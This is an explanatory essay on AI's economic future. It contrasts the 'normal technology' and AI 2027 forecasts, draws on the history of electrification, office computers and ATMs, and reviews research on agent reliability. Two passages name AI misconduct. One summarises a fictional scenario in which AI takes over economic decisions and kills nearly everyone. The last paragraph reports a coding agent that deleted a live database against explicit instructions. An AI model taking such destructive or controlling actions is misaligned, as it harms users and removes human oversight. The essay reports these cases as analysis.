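# Will AI mainly change office work, or will it run economies and settle space?

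## What are the rival forecasts, and what would each look like?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as reading a contract, answering a customer or planning a route. The current debate about its future is mostly about large language models, which are programs containing billions of adjustable numbers. Developers tune those numbers by training the program to predict the next fragment of text across a huge amount of writing, then train it further on human feedback and on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model can then converse, draft, translate and write software. OpenAI, an American company, brought such a model to a mass audience with ChatGPT in late 2022.

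An AI model on its own only returns an answer, but an AI agent is a system that uses a model and software tools to carry out a task with many steps. Given a goal, it runs a search or edits a file, reads the result and picks the next step, sometimes for hours. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, mentions some large jobs that agents have now done, including converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

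Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if most of the economy comes to use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Electricity and computing are examples. Diffusion, in which people and firms adopt a technology and build it into what they do, can lag far behind the invention. Few participants in this debate deny that AI is a general-purpose technology. The disagreement is over whether it will remain comparable to electricity and computing or go on to do nearly everything people can do.

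Writers use two terms loosely for that further step. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of them. Definitions vary so much that two people who both predict "AGI by 2030" may be predicting quite different things. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median person, but they reserve superintelligence for a system that would outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models largely drafted and RAND staff checked, collects eight definitions of AGI. The one in OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. Another requires a change in society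 as large as the Industrial Revolution. A third compares models with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and by that measure OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent.

### Four pictures of 2035

In one forecast, AI is still **an office tool that people operate** in 2035. Employees of an insurance company, for example, would spend less of the day writing and calculating than their predecessors did, and more of it telling agents what to do, checking the results and taking responsibility for them. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference, compares such a worker to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the lifting. Narayanan thinks software engineering already works this way. This outcome would be hard to spot in national statistics. Growth would stay within its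 usual range, unemployment would look ordinary, and the occupations most exposed to AI would keep as many workers or add more. The figures for spring 2026 also fit that description. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reported average growth, American unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and pay for radiologists. But those figures cannot rule out a more radical 2035, because all four outcomes could begin this way.

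If AI instead **replaces much white-collar work**, meaning paid work done mainly with information and usually at a computer, the same company needs a fraction of the staff. A few people handle disputes, meet clients and carry legal responsibility, while the firm buys its claims assessment and bookkeeping by the batch. Genewein and colleagues use the phrase "cognitive industrialization" for a world in which mental work becomes a commodity like this. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls by a factor of four each year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. They add that the saving could shrink because more advanced models may need far more computing, and tasks that still require people would become bottlenecks that slow the whole process.

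The figures that would distinguish this outcome from the office-tool one are employment and pay in white-collar occupations relative to other work, and the share of national income that goes to wages. Heavy AI use fits both outcomes, so usage figures would not separate them. If white-collar employment, relative pay and the wage share fell for years while output kept rising, a recession could not easily explain it. Owners, voters and courts would still decide how resources are distributed.

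That changes if **AI makes an economy's main allocation decisions**, such as which factories get built, who receives credit, and where materials and workers go. This could happen through economic planning, in which a central authority decides what is produced and who gets it, rather than prices and separate owners. It could also happen gradually, as thousands of firms each hand their own decisions to an AI while still trading at market prices.

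The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional chronicle presented as plausible. In its scenario for 2028, America and China create special economic zones where AI serves as central planner and governments waive the usual rules. Human workers there build factories, following an AI's detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Outside the zones, a visitor might notice little change. The leading AI system still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and by 2029 most managers are only pretending to do their jobs. There is no standard statistic for this shift. A useful one would measure how much investment, lending and public spending goes ahead without a person's judgement. How often people overrule the AI would be even more informative, because people could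 keep signing off on decisions long after they had stopped thinking about them.

The fourth picture is **AI-run industry that expands into space**. It begins with what some writers call an industrial explosion, in which physical output grows faster and faster once machines can build more machines without human labour. In AI 2027, special economic zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and most new capacity goes into building more capacity. The human economy doubles about every twenty years, but AI 2027 gives the robot economy a doubling time of about a year, or less while it can trade with everyone else. Factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean, then take over land where people live, and spread through the solar system. By 2035 the robot economy has launched trillions of tons of planetary material and turned it into rings of satellites around the sun. In this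 ending, one of two, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. It is at least conceivable that industry could expand into space with its human owners still alive.

If AI were running economies and settling space, it would show in how fast physical output doubles and how many tons of material industry launches from Earth or mines elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues take superintelligence seriously, but they warn that it might not be able to build Dyson spheres, vast structures around a star to capture its energy.

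### Who expects what

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in an April 2025 essay that AI is a normal technology. They expect its effects to unfold over decades, like those of earlier general-purpose technologies, because organisations change more slowly than models do, and they expect people to stay in control. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect a sharp break. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, their reply from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo founded, predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better.

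Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also expects AGI early. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite him and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as expecting it by about 2030. According to Thompson, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 percent.

Economists who model several paths treat the size of AI's economic effect as uncertain because it depends on their assumptions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares some published estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a modest gain. Goldman Sachs has put the gain from widespread adoption at 7 percent of world output over ten years, or roughly 0.7 of a percentage point of extra growth a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who is not an academic economist, suggests that growth could reach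 30 percent a year by the end of this decade, a rate at which an economy doubles in under three years.

The word "normal" has caused much confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, and Narayanan says outright that he does not mean a mundane object like a hammer or a toothbrush. Even careful readers think they expect less. Genewein and colleagues, for instance, summarise "normal technology" as having effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that their expectations for jobs are towards the aggressive end of labour economists' predictions.

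Kokotajlo and colleagues open by claiming that superhuman AI will have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution. The other camp also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, so the two are closer on the size of the change than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree more about time and control. Kokotajlo's camp expects the change within a decade and fears that people will lose control of it, while the other expects several decades of reorganisation, during which people keep deciding how to use the machines.

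### What AI can do, how fast it spreads, and who decides

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: what AI can do, how fast people and firms adopt it, and who makes the decisions. Sarma and colleagues illustrate the difference between the first two. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because the first is predicting when a capability will arrive and the second when its effects will. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the median year for the full automation of labour was 2116.

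Part of that difference comes from wording, according to the review, so the 69 years is not a measured lag. The lags of earlier technologies also may not recur with AI. A developer can offer a new model to the whole world in an afternoon, and a capable enough system might help with its own rollout. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people don't necessarily use a capability soon after it becomes available. Almost a year after ChatGPT first included "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users turned to them on a given day. That was partly because of the product's design, and use rose steeply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Developers can remove barriers of this kind quickly, but others lie in law, training and the way organisations are set up.

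People could keep making the decisions even if extremely capable AI were used everywhere, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor predict and also recommend. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising their essay, describes a division of labour in which a growing proportion of people's jobs consists of working with AI and controlling it. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether people or AI are in control. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most of the big decisions in running a company. That is one blogger's reading of the interview, but if an executive can reject the AI's advice and never does, the AI is effectively running the company, even if it is formally just a tool.

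In November 2025, members of both camps signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. Kokotajlo and his co-authors are open to handing over some responsibilities once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are safe to trust.

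### Why "mainly" and the date matter so much

The four outcomes can follow one another, and some can coexist. In the Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reporter asked Kokotajlo about life in 2030. He said he was unsure, but that if people kept AI under control, he could imagine most lives staying largely the same, with special economic zones full of robot factories nearby. AI in that world would mainly be changing office work if we count the people affected, but perhaps only for a few years if we measure output. A zone that began with 1 percent of the economy and doubled every year would match everything else in about seven years.

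The forecasts of Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, show how much the answer can depend on the date. In the joint statement in Asterisk, he agreed that early 2029 will probably look basically like today, with people still doing most jobs. None of the signatories would be very surprised if AI at the end of 2029 still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. Yet Lifland's median date for strong AGI, systems that do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and cheaper, was 2035. It had been 2031 when the chronicle came out that April. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and that of another co-author, Thomas Larsen, was 2033. Lifland therefore expects something close to the office-tool world in 2029, but gives better than even odds that machines able to replace nearly everyone will exist by the late 2030s. A median of 2035 also leaves half of his probability on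 later dates, or on never.

Asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they gave no scenario because they think human choices can still produce radically different futures. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls their view "as much a prescription as a prediction." This makes their forecast harder to check than a dated one. The office-tool picture of 2035 is a reconstruction from what they say about work, and they did not give that date themselves.

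Their opponents have also begun to mix forecast and recommendation. Rodriguez and Cox describe a 2026 sequel from Kokotajlo's team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which America and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen spoke of spreading the transition over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, and said the world was not on that course. So 2040 is the date his team wants, which is later than the date they expect if nobody intervenes. Even on the slower path, AI would be far more than an office tool, since Rodriguez and Cox say that path would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year".

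## How did email, the internet and earlier technologies change office work?

People who expect AI to take decades to transform the economy usually cite two precedents, electric motors in factories and computers in offices. Both spread for years before economists could find much benefit in national statistics. Both also changed which jobs employers needed people for, and computers did so in offices, which AI is now entering.

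### The electric factory

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used the history of electrification to explain why productivity had grown so slowly despite rapid innovation in computing. In a longer version of the argument, David (1989) suggested that people in 1900 might have said they saw dynamos (electric generators) "everywhere but in the economic statistics." Edison's light bulb was then about twenty years old, but only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023).

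A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned metal shafts that ran the length of the building under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were working, and how a single breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines also had to stand in rows beside the shafts, even where a different order would have suited the work better.

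Many factory owners at first simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. In a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. This could save fuel, but fuel for power was only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product. Some factories went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. Even at the top of both ranges, that saving lowers the product's cost by less than 1 percent.

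The larger gain came when engineers removed the shafts and put a motor on every machine, which was called unit drive. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the factory faster. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafting, so builders could make them lighter and keep them to one storey. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of engineering, summarised reports from manufacturers that electric motors often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The figures may be generous, because they were the manufacturers' own estimates and Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors. But customers agreed that the benefit was higher output rather than savings on power. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed motors even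 if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

The first factory motor probably started work in 1883. Electric motors supplied 25 percent of the power for driving machinery by 1909, just over half by 1919 and nearly 80 percent by 1929, so the change took about 45 years. David's main explanation for the delay is that the old factories still worked and it did not pay to scrap them. Architects and electrical engineers also had to learn to design the new kind of plant, one industry at a time. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that electricity from the regional power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914, and that the 1920s were a good time to invest in new buildings.

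The gains were large when they came. David and Wright measure them by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and its growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing.

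Changes in the labor market also contributed. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year before 1914. Industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to prices in about a decade, and employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep them. David and Wright credit electrification and these changes together, and their evidence does not show how much the motors would have achieved alone.

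British industry adopted electricity faster than American industry but gained less from it. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as those in the United States. As a latecomer, it could copy a finished technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 percent before the First World War. David and Wright suspect that American firms had more suitable managers and a better supply of workers with a high-school education.

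### Computers, email and the people who worked with them

Computers reached office workers faster than motors had reached machines. *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, covers the first years of the personal computer. NCES's *Percent of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers* and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) continue the series with government figures. The surveys do not all cover the same ages, so small differences between them mean little.

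| Year | American workers using a computer at work | Using the internet or email at work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | about 25% | no figure | NBER |
| 1989 | more than 33% | no figure | NBER |
| 1993 | 45.8% | no figure | NCES |
| 1997 | 49.8% | no figure | NCES |
| 2001 | 53.3% | 38.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2003 | 55.5% | 41.7% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Growth in computer use at work slowed from more than two percentage points a year before 1993 to about one point a year afterwards. By then most people whose jobs suited a computer already had one. In 2003 about 80 percent of managers and professionals used a computer at work, compared with two-thirds of sales and office staff and only about a quarter of workers in construction, factories and transport.

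Email spread more quickly because many people already had computers on their desks. HispanicAd's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (2005), a trade site's report on census figures, gives the share of adults using email or instant messaging, at home or at work, as 12 percent in 1997 and 55 percent in 2003.

A manager in 1975 might dictate a letter to a secretary, who typed it and often had to retype a whole page to correct one sentence. A clerk filed the carbon copy, and if the letter was for a colleague in another building, a messenger from the post room carried it there. Word processing ended the retyping, email replaced most internal post, and searchable computer files replaced much of the filing. Managers began typing their own messages, and in 2003 more than half of the people who used a computer at work used it to keep a calendar, which had once been a secretary's job.

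Computers also created work. In the 1970s offices bought dedicated word processors, machines designed for repetitive documents such as contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers displaced them in the mid-1980s because buyers thought general-purpose machines were more flexible. According to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, that flexibility meant that the person writing a letter now had to deal with company style sheets, backups, file servers and faulty equipment, which could use up the time the computer saved. He doubts that this was the average experience, but few firms kept track of the time lost. Offices also began to produce things they had rarely made before, such as typeset brochures and illustrated slides, and they needed people to enter data and help colleagues whose software had stopped working.

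David's larger complaint is that firms bought personal computers without rethinking how they organised work, just as mill owners had attached electric motors to their old shafts.

NBER reports that the industries in which computer use grew most tended to shift their staff away from clerical and service workers and towards managers and professionals. Typing pools disappeared, and the remaining secretaries typically each supported more people. Autor, Katz and Krueger estimate that computers may explain 30 to 50 percent of the extra growth in demand for more-skilled workers after 1970. That estimate relies heavily on comparisons between industries, which cannot easily rule out that firms already hiring more graduates bought more computers for them.

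Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, explains why computers helped some office workers and harmed others. A conventional computer program follows explicit rules, and so did much clerical work, such as keeping accounts or checking stock. A doctor choosing a treatment, or a lawyer deciding how to argue a case, also relies on judgement that nobody has written down as rules. Computers could not supply that judgement, but they made the information it required much easier to get. A lawyer who could find the relevant precedents in minutes had more time to work out how to use them, which made the lawyer's judgement more valuable.

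For lawyers, the technology did little more than change their tools, but it removed a whole layer of other jobs from their offices. The earnings of people with degrees, especially graduate degrees, rose steeply. Many people who would once have found clerical or factory jobs went into cleaning, catering and security instead, where the extra competition held down already low wages.

### Why the gains were hard to find

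In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. By David's figures, American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. Computers cannot have started that slowdown, since it began well before most offices had them, but the puzzle was why they had not ended it.

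Economists offered several explanations, and more than one may be right. Some thought the statistics missed real benefits, such as being able to book a flight by telephone at any hour. Others pointed out that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. In 1979 computers and other office machines provided at most 1.5 percent of the services that American firms got from their equipment, although that rose to about 14 percent by 1990. David argued that the economy was partway through a slow reorganisation, as it had been with electricity in 1900.

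A few years later, productivity did pick up, which seemed to support David's argument. Output per hour in American business grew by nearly 3 percent a year from about 1995 to 2004, roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades. Growth then fell back to about 1.5 percent a year. The slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis cannot be the whole explanation. Economists still disagree about whether the boom came mainly from a one-off gain as businesses reorganised around computers and the internet, or from unusually fast improvement in computer chips. In David and Wright's account, the surge of the 1920s began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s, whereas the computer boom lasted only about a decade.

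Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have since described one reason gains can appear late, which they call the productivity J-curve. According to the summary in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026), a general-purpose technology can require large investments in organisation and know-how that statisticians do not measure at first.

A hypothetical firm of 100 people produces $10 million of services a year, or $100,000 a head. It installs a new computer system, and for two years ten employees spend all their time redesigning procedures and training their colleagues. The other 90 produce $9 million a year, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, to $90,000 a head. But the ten are producing a better way of working, which costs the firm $1 million a year in lost sales. If statisticians counted that work as an investment worth what it cost, measured output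 would still be $10 million a year.

In the third year, the ten return to their old jobs, and the new procedures raise everyone's output by 15 percent. Measured productivity rises 28 percent, from $90,000 to $115,000 per worker, although the firm is only 15 percent more productive than when it started. Some of that 15 percent is a return on the $2 million it gave up earlier. The statistics first understate the firm's progress and then overstate it, and the curve looks like a J because it dips and then rises above its starting point.

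A firm that spent those two years on a useless reorganisation would show the same dip. David warned in 2000 that firms can waste resources on approaches that don't work and that nothing guarantees a recovery. A boom can therefore follow weak productivity figures early in a technology's life, but those figures are not evidence that one is coming. David and Wright think their comparison showed that people in the 1990s were disappointed in computers too soon, but they reject using the dynamo's history to predict how fast computers would spread or whether productivity would surge.

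### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bank tellers are a popular example of workers who kept their jobs after machines began doing their work. American banks installed hundreds of thousands of automated teller machines (ATMs) from the 1970s onwards, but the number of tellers held steady at around half a million. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. With those figures, 100 branches employing 2,000 tellers would become 143 branches employing about 1,860, so the new branches made up for most of the loss. Tellers also counted less cash and spent more time selling loans and credit cards.

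ATMs were not the only cause of this. During the same years, changes in American law made it easier for banks to open branches in other states, and banks would probably have expanded somewhat even without ATMs.

Once customers could pay bills and deposit cheques online or by phone, they had less reason to visit a branch. Banks closed branches, and the number of tellers fell from more than half a million around 2010 to under 400,000 by 2022. Mergers and cost-cutting after the financial crisis also contributed to the decline.

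ATMs took over one task in bank branches, which still needed people for the others, but online banking removed much of the need for the branches themselves. Someone studying tellers in 2005 would have had good evidence that automation was compatible with stable employment in that job, but employment did not stay stable over the next two decades.

### Where AI may differ

Electric motors needed power stations, cables and often a new building, and someone had to buy and connect office computers. **AI arrives over networks that already exist**, on machines that office workers already use. Ruan cites research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that workers took up chatbots quickly but that earnings and recorded hours changed little in the first years. That fits the older pattern, in which people get a tool long before their employer reorganises work around it. Existing networks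 remove the wait for equipment, but an employer still has to redesign how, for example, a claims department works.

**Unlike the electric motor, AI could also help with its own installation.** Replacing old software is one of the slow and expensive steps in changing how an office works, and AI agents can sometimes do it quickly, as in the program conversion mentioned earlier. It is conjecture that AI will also shorten the other steps. A firm still has to decide who is responsible when the system makes a mistake, renegotiate contracts and persuade its staff to work differently. AI can draft a plan for all of this, but there is not yet much evidence that firms reorganise any faster as a result.

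AI would differ most seriously from earlier technologies if it **did the new tasks it creates**. Electricity created demand for electricians, telephone networks for operators, and computers for people who could enter data, prepare slides and help colleagues with software problems. People got these jobs because the machines of the time could not do them. An AI system can already attempt much of the equivalent work, including helping confused users and checking another system's output. Whether it will do most of that work well enough to replace people is conjecture, but past experience gives little reassurance that it won't. Ruan, summarising Autor's earlier research, notes that new kinds of work have been important in the past but have never appeared automatically.

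Autor hopes that AI could rebuild some of the middle-paid work that computers destroyed, by guiding people without elite training through decisions that now require a doctor or a lawyer. He calls this a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast. He argues that because AI learns from examples, it can pick up judgement that nobody could write down as rules. The need for that judgement protected professionals from the last generation of computers. But if AI acquires enough of it to guide a less-trained worker through a difficult case, it may also be able to handle the case without the worker.

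## Why might AI spread slowly even if it improves quickly?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly even if models keep improving quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn that readers who adopted their view after a disappointing new model may have misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough tomorrow would be no reason to abandon it. In their account, a better model changes the economy only after companies have turned it into useful products, people have learned to use those products, and organisations and laws have adapted.

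### From a better model to a reorganised industry

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages: capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation. They based these stages on an older theory of how innovations spread. Programmers took up AI sooner than most other professionals, so software engineering is a good place to see how far AI has moved through the stages.

Capabilities are what a model can do, such as writing working code or finding a bug. They are awkward to use if a programmer has to copy every line between a chat window and a project. Products such as coding agents avoid this by working directly on the project's files. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses an AI code editor as his example of a product and warns that tests of a model don't show whether products that use it are any good.

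During early adoption, individuals learn what the products are good for. Many programmers began with "vibe coding", describing a program and accepting the code with little or no inspection. Narayanan says in his keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that they have since found this is not the best way to make software that customers depend on, and have developed more careful ways of supervising agents. AI companies have started to help customers through this stage. OpenAI engineers work with the farm-machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides.

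Adaptation is the stage in which whole organisations and industries change, and Narayanan thinks it has barely begun even in software. Software companies now write one program and sell it to as many customers as possible, partly because programs are expensive to write. He speculates that if agents could produce ten million lines of code without serious bugs, each team might have its own software, and businesses might stop buying it from software companies. A hospital that replaced its patient records system this way would need staff who could specify the new one, and it would have to take over security and maintenance from its supplier. It might also have to satisfy a regulator that had only inspected products used by hundreds of hospitals.

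Narayanan expects this stage to take decades, mainly because it did with the electric factory. He and Kapoor also point out that some changes need many parties to agree, and that institutions can fail to act even when everyone can see the harm of not acting. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. But air traffic control is close to a worst case, since a mistake can kill hundreds of people and airlines can't switch to a rival controller. A small software company can reorganise in a few weeks. His estimate of decades is a judgement from history, and nobody has yet been able to measure how fast adaptation to AI will go.

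### Two agents that are right 70 percent of the time

One obstacle arises early, while companies are still trying to turn models into products. Users often complain that agents are unreliable, and Narayanan argues that the usual tests don't detect this. He gives the example of two agents that each get 70 percent of their tasks right.

Suppose an insurer tries both agents on the same 1,000 claims. The steady agent gets 700 right every time and the other 300 wrong every time, and those 300 are the claims with handwritten documents. The insurer can send handwritten claims to its staff and let the agent decide the rest. The erratic agent has a 30 percent chance of getting any claim wrong, handwritten or not. It also makes about 300 mistakes, but nobody knows which decisions are wrong, so someone has to check all 1,000. That could take nearly as long as deciding the claims from scratch.

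An ordinary benchmark would give both agents the same score. If the insurer ran every claim five times, the steady agent would get 700 claims right on all five attempts, but the erratic agent would do so on only about 168, because 0.7 to the fifth power is about 0.168. A majority vote of the erratic agent's five answers would be right about 84 percent of the time if its mistakes were independent. But that would cost five times as much and still leave around 160 claims wrong, and the insurer wouldn't know which ones.

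Even the steady agent can safely work unsupervised only if staff can recognise the difficult claims in advance and new claims still resemble the ones in the trial.

### How much reliability has improved

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks, such as researching a question on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline. The paper assessed their reliability on four dimensions taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

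Consistency means getting the same result on the same task, so the team ran each task five times. Robustness means coping when conditions change. The team reworded instructions, reformatted dates and other data, and gave each use of a tool a 20 percent chance of a fault. To measure predictability, they asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. Operational safety covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as a requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how much harm its errors could do.

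The main consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over many runs, the insurer's steady agent would score 1 and its erratic agent would score (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranks 15 agents by overall reliability, the average of their consistency, predictability and robustness scores. It scores safety separately.

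| Measure | Lowest-ranked agent | Most accurate agent | Top-ranked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Narayanan says in the keynote that accuracy rose sharply over the two years, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on the general-assistant tasks.

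About three-quarters of the difference in reliability between the lowest-ranked and top-ranked agents comes from predictability. Newer models are much better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but they often can't tell which of their answers are wrong. The team measured how often an agent was more confident in a success than in a failure. Guessing would score 0.5, the most accurate agent scored 0.54, and no agent scored above 0.75. An insurer could not rely on such an agent to pick out the claims a person should check.

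The raw scores exaggerate how far reliability lags, because it started high and had less room to rise. Between the lowest and highest scores in the group, the share of failed tasks fell by 76 percent, from 83.3 to 20 percent, while the shortfall from perfect reliability fell by 58 percent, from 0.31 to 0.13. Reliability still lags on this measure, but it improved more than the phrase "five or ten percentage points" suggests.

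The results also call for caution because two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of work, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample. The team corrected its consistency formula after readers found that it gave zero to any task without a unanimous result. The general finding still held after the correction.

In *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. Accuracy could become so high that the pattern of the remaining errors stops mattering. They think this would take between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy for high-stakes work without supervision, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. At 99.9 percent, the insurer would still get one claim in 1,000 wrong. They also calculate that if reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100 percent in about three years.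 They don't expect a straight line, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 percent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99 percent, but two years of data are too little to show which pattern is right.

Reliability matters much less when a person reviews the work before it takes effect. That helps explain why coding assistants spread so widely despite their mistakes. It also suggests that AI use could become nearly universal in offices while firms still hesitate to let agents work unsupervised.

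### Deciding, executing and delivering

Even if an agent wrote perfect code, programmers would still have plenty to do. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding means finding out what customers need and specifying what the program should do. Executing means writing and debugging the code. Delivering means testing the program, fitting it into the customer's systems, maintaining it and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it.

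In the keynote, Narayanan says execution was only "maybe one-third" of the work to begin with. Suppose a software project takes 30 hours, ten of them spent writing code. If AI writes the code ten times as fast as a person, the project takes 21 hours. A far better model that wrote the code instantly would save only one more hour. The project would then take 20 hours, so the whole job would be 1.5 times as fast as without AI.

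The one-third figure is a rough estimate, and the calculation assumes that the other 20 hours stay the same. Narayanan thinks they may be growing, since people who can produce more code have more to specify and check. If they grew to 25 hours, the project would be only 1.2 times as fast as before. But if AI halved them to 10, the project would be three times as fast.

The forecast depends on whether AI can help with deciding and delivering as much as it does with coding. Agents can already draft specifications and write tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better capabilities alone won't overcome the resistance in these parts of the job. According to Wladawsky-Berger, they think deciding and delivering both require a deep understanding of the code, the business and the setting in which the software runs.

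The argument about responsibility is more convincing than the one about understanding. However good an agent is, a customer may still want a person or company to answer for its failures. But an agent can already read an entire codebase faster than any engineer, and it isn't obvious why a better model couldn't understand it as well as an engineer does.

### Unwritten knowledge, old systems and the law

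In an extract from the same essay in Machine Learning Times, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most other professions are probably better protected from mass layoffs than software, because software has few regulatory barriers. Those professions also have their own problems putting AI to use.

Much of what experienced workers know has never been written down. A claims handler may know that one local garage inflates its bills, or that a certain form is nearly always wrong. A model can't use this knowledge until someone supplies it. An AI agent handling claims must also work with the insurer's existing systems, some of which may be decades old, without damaging their records. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

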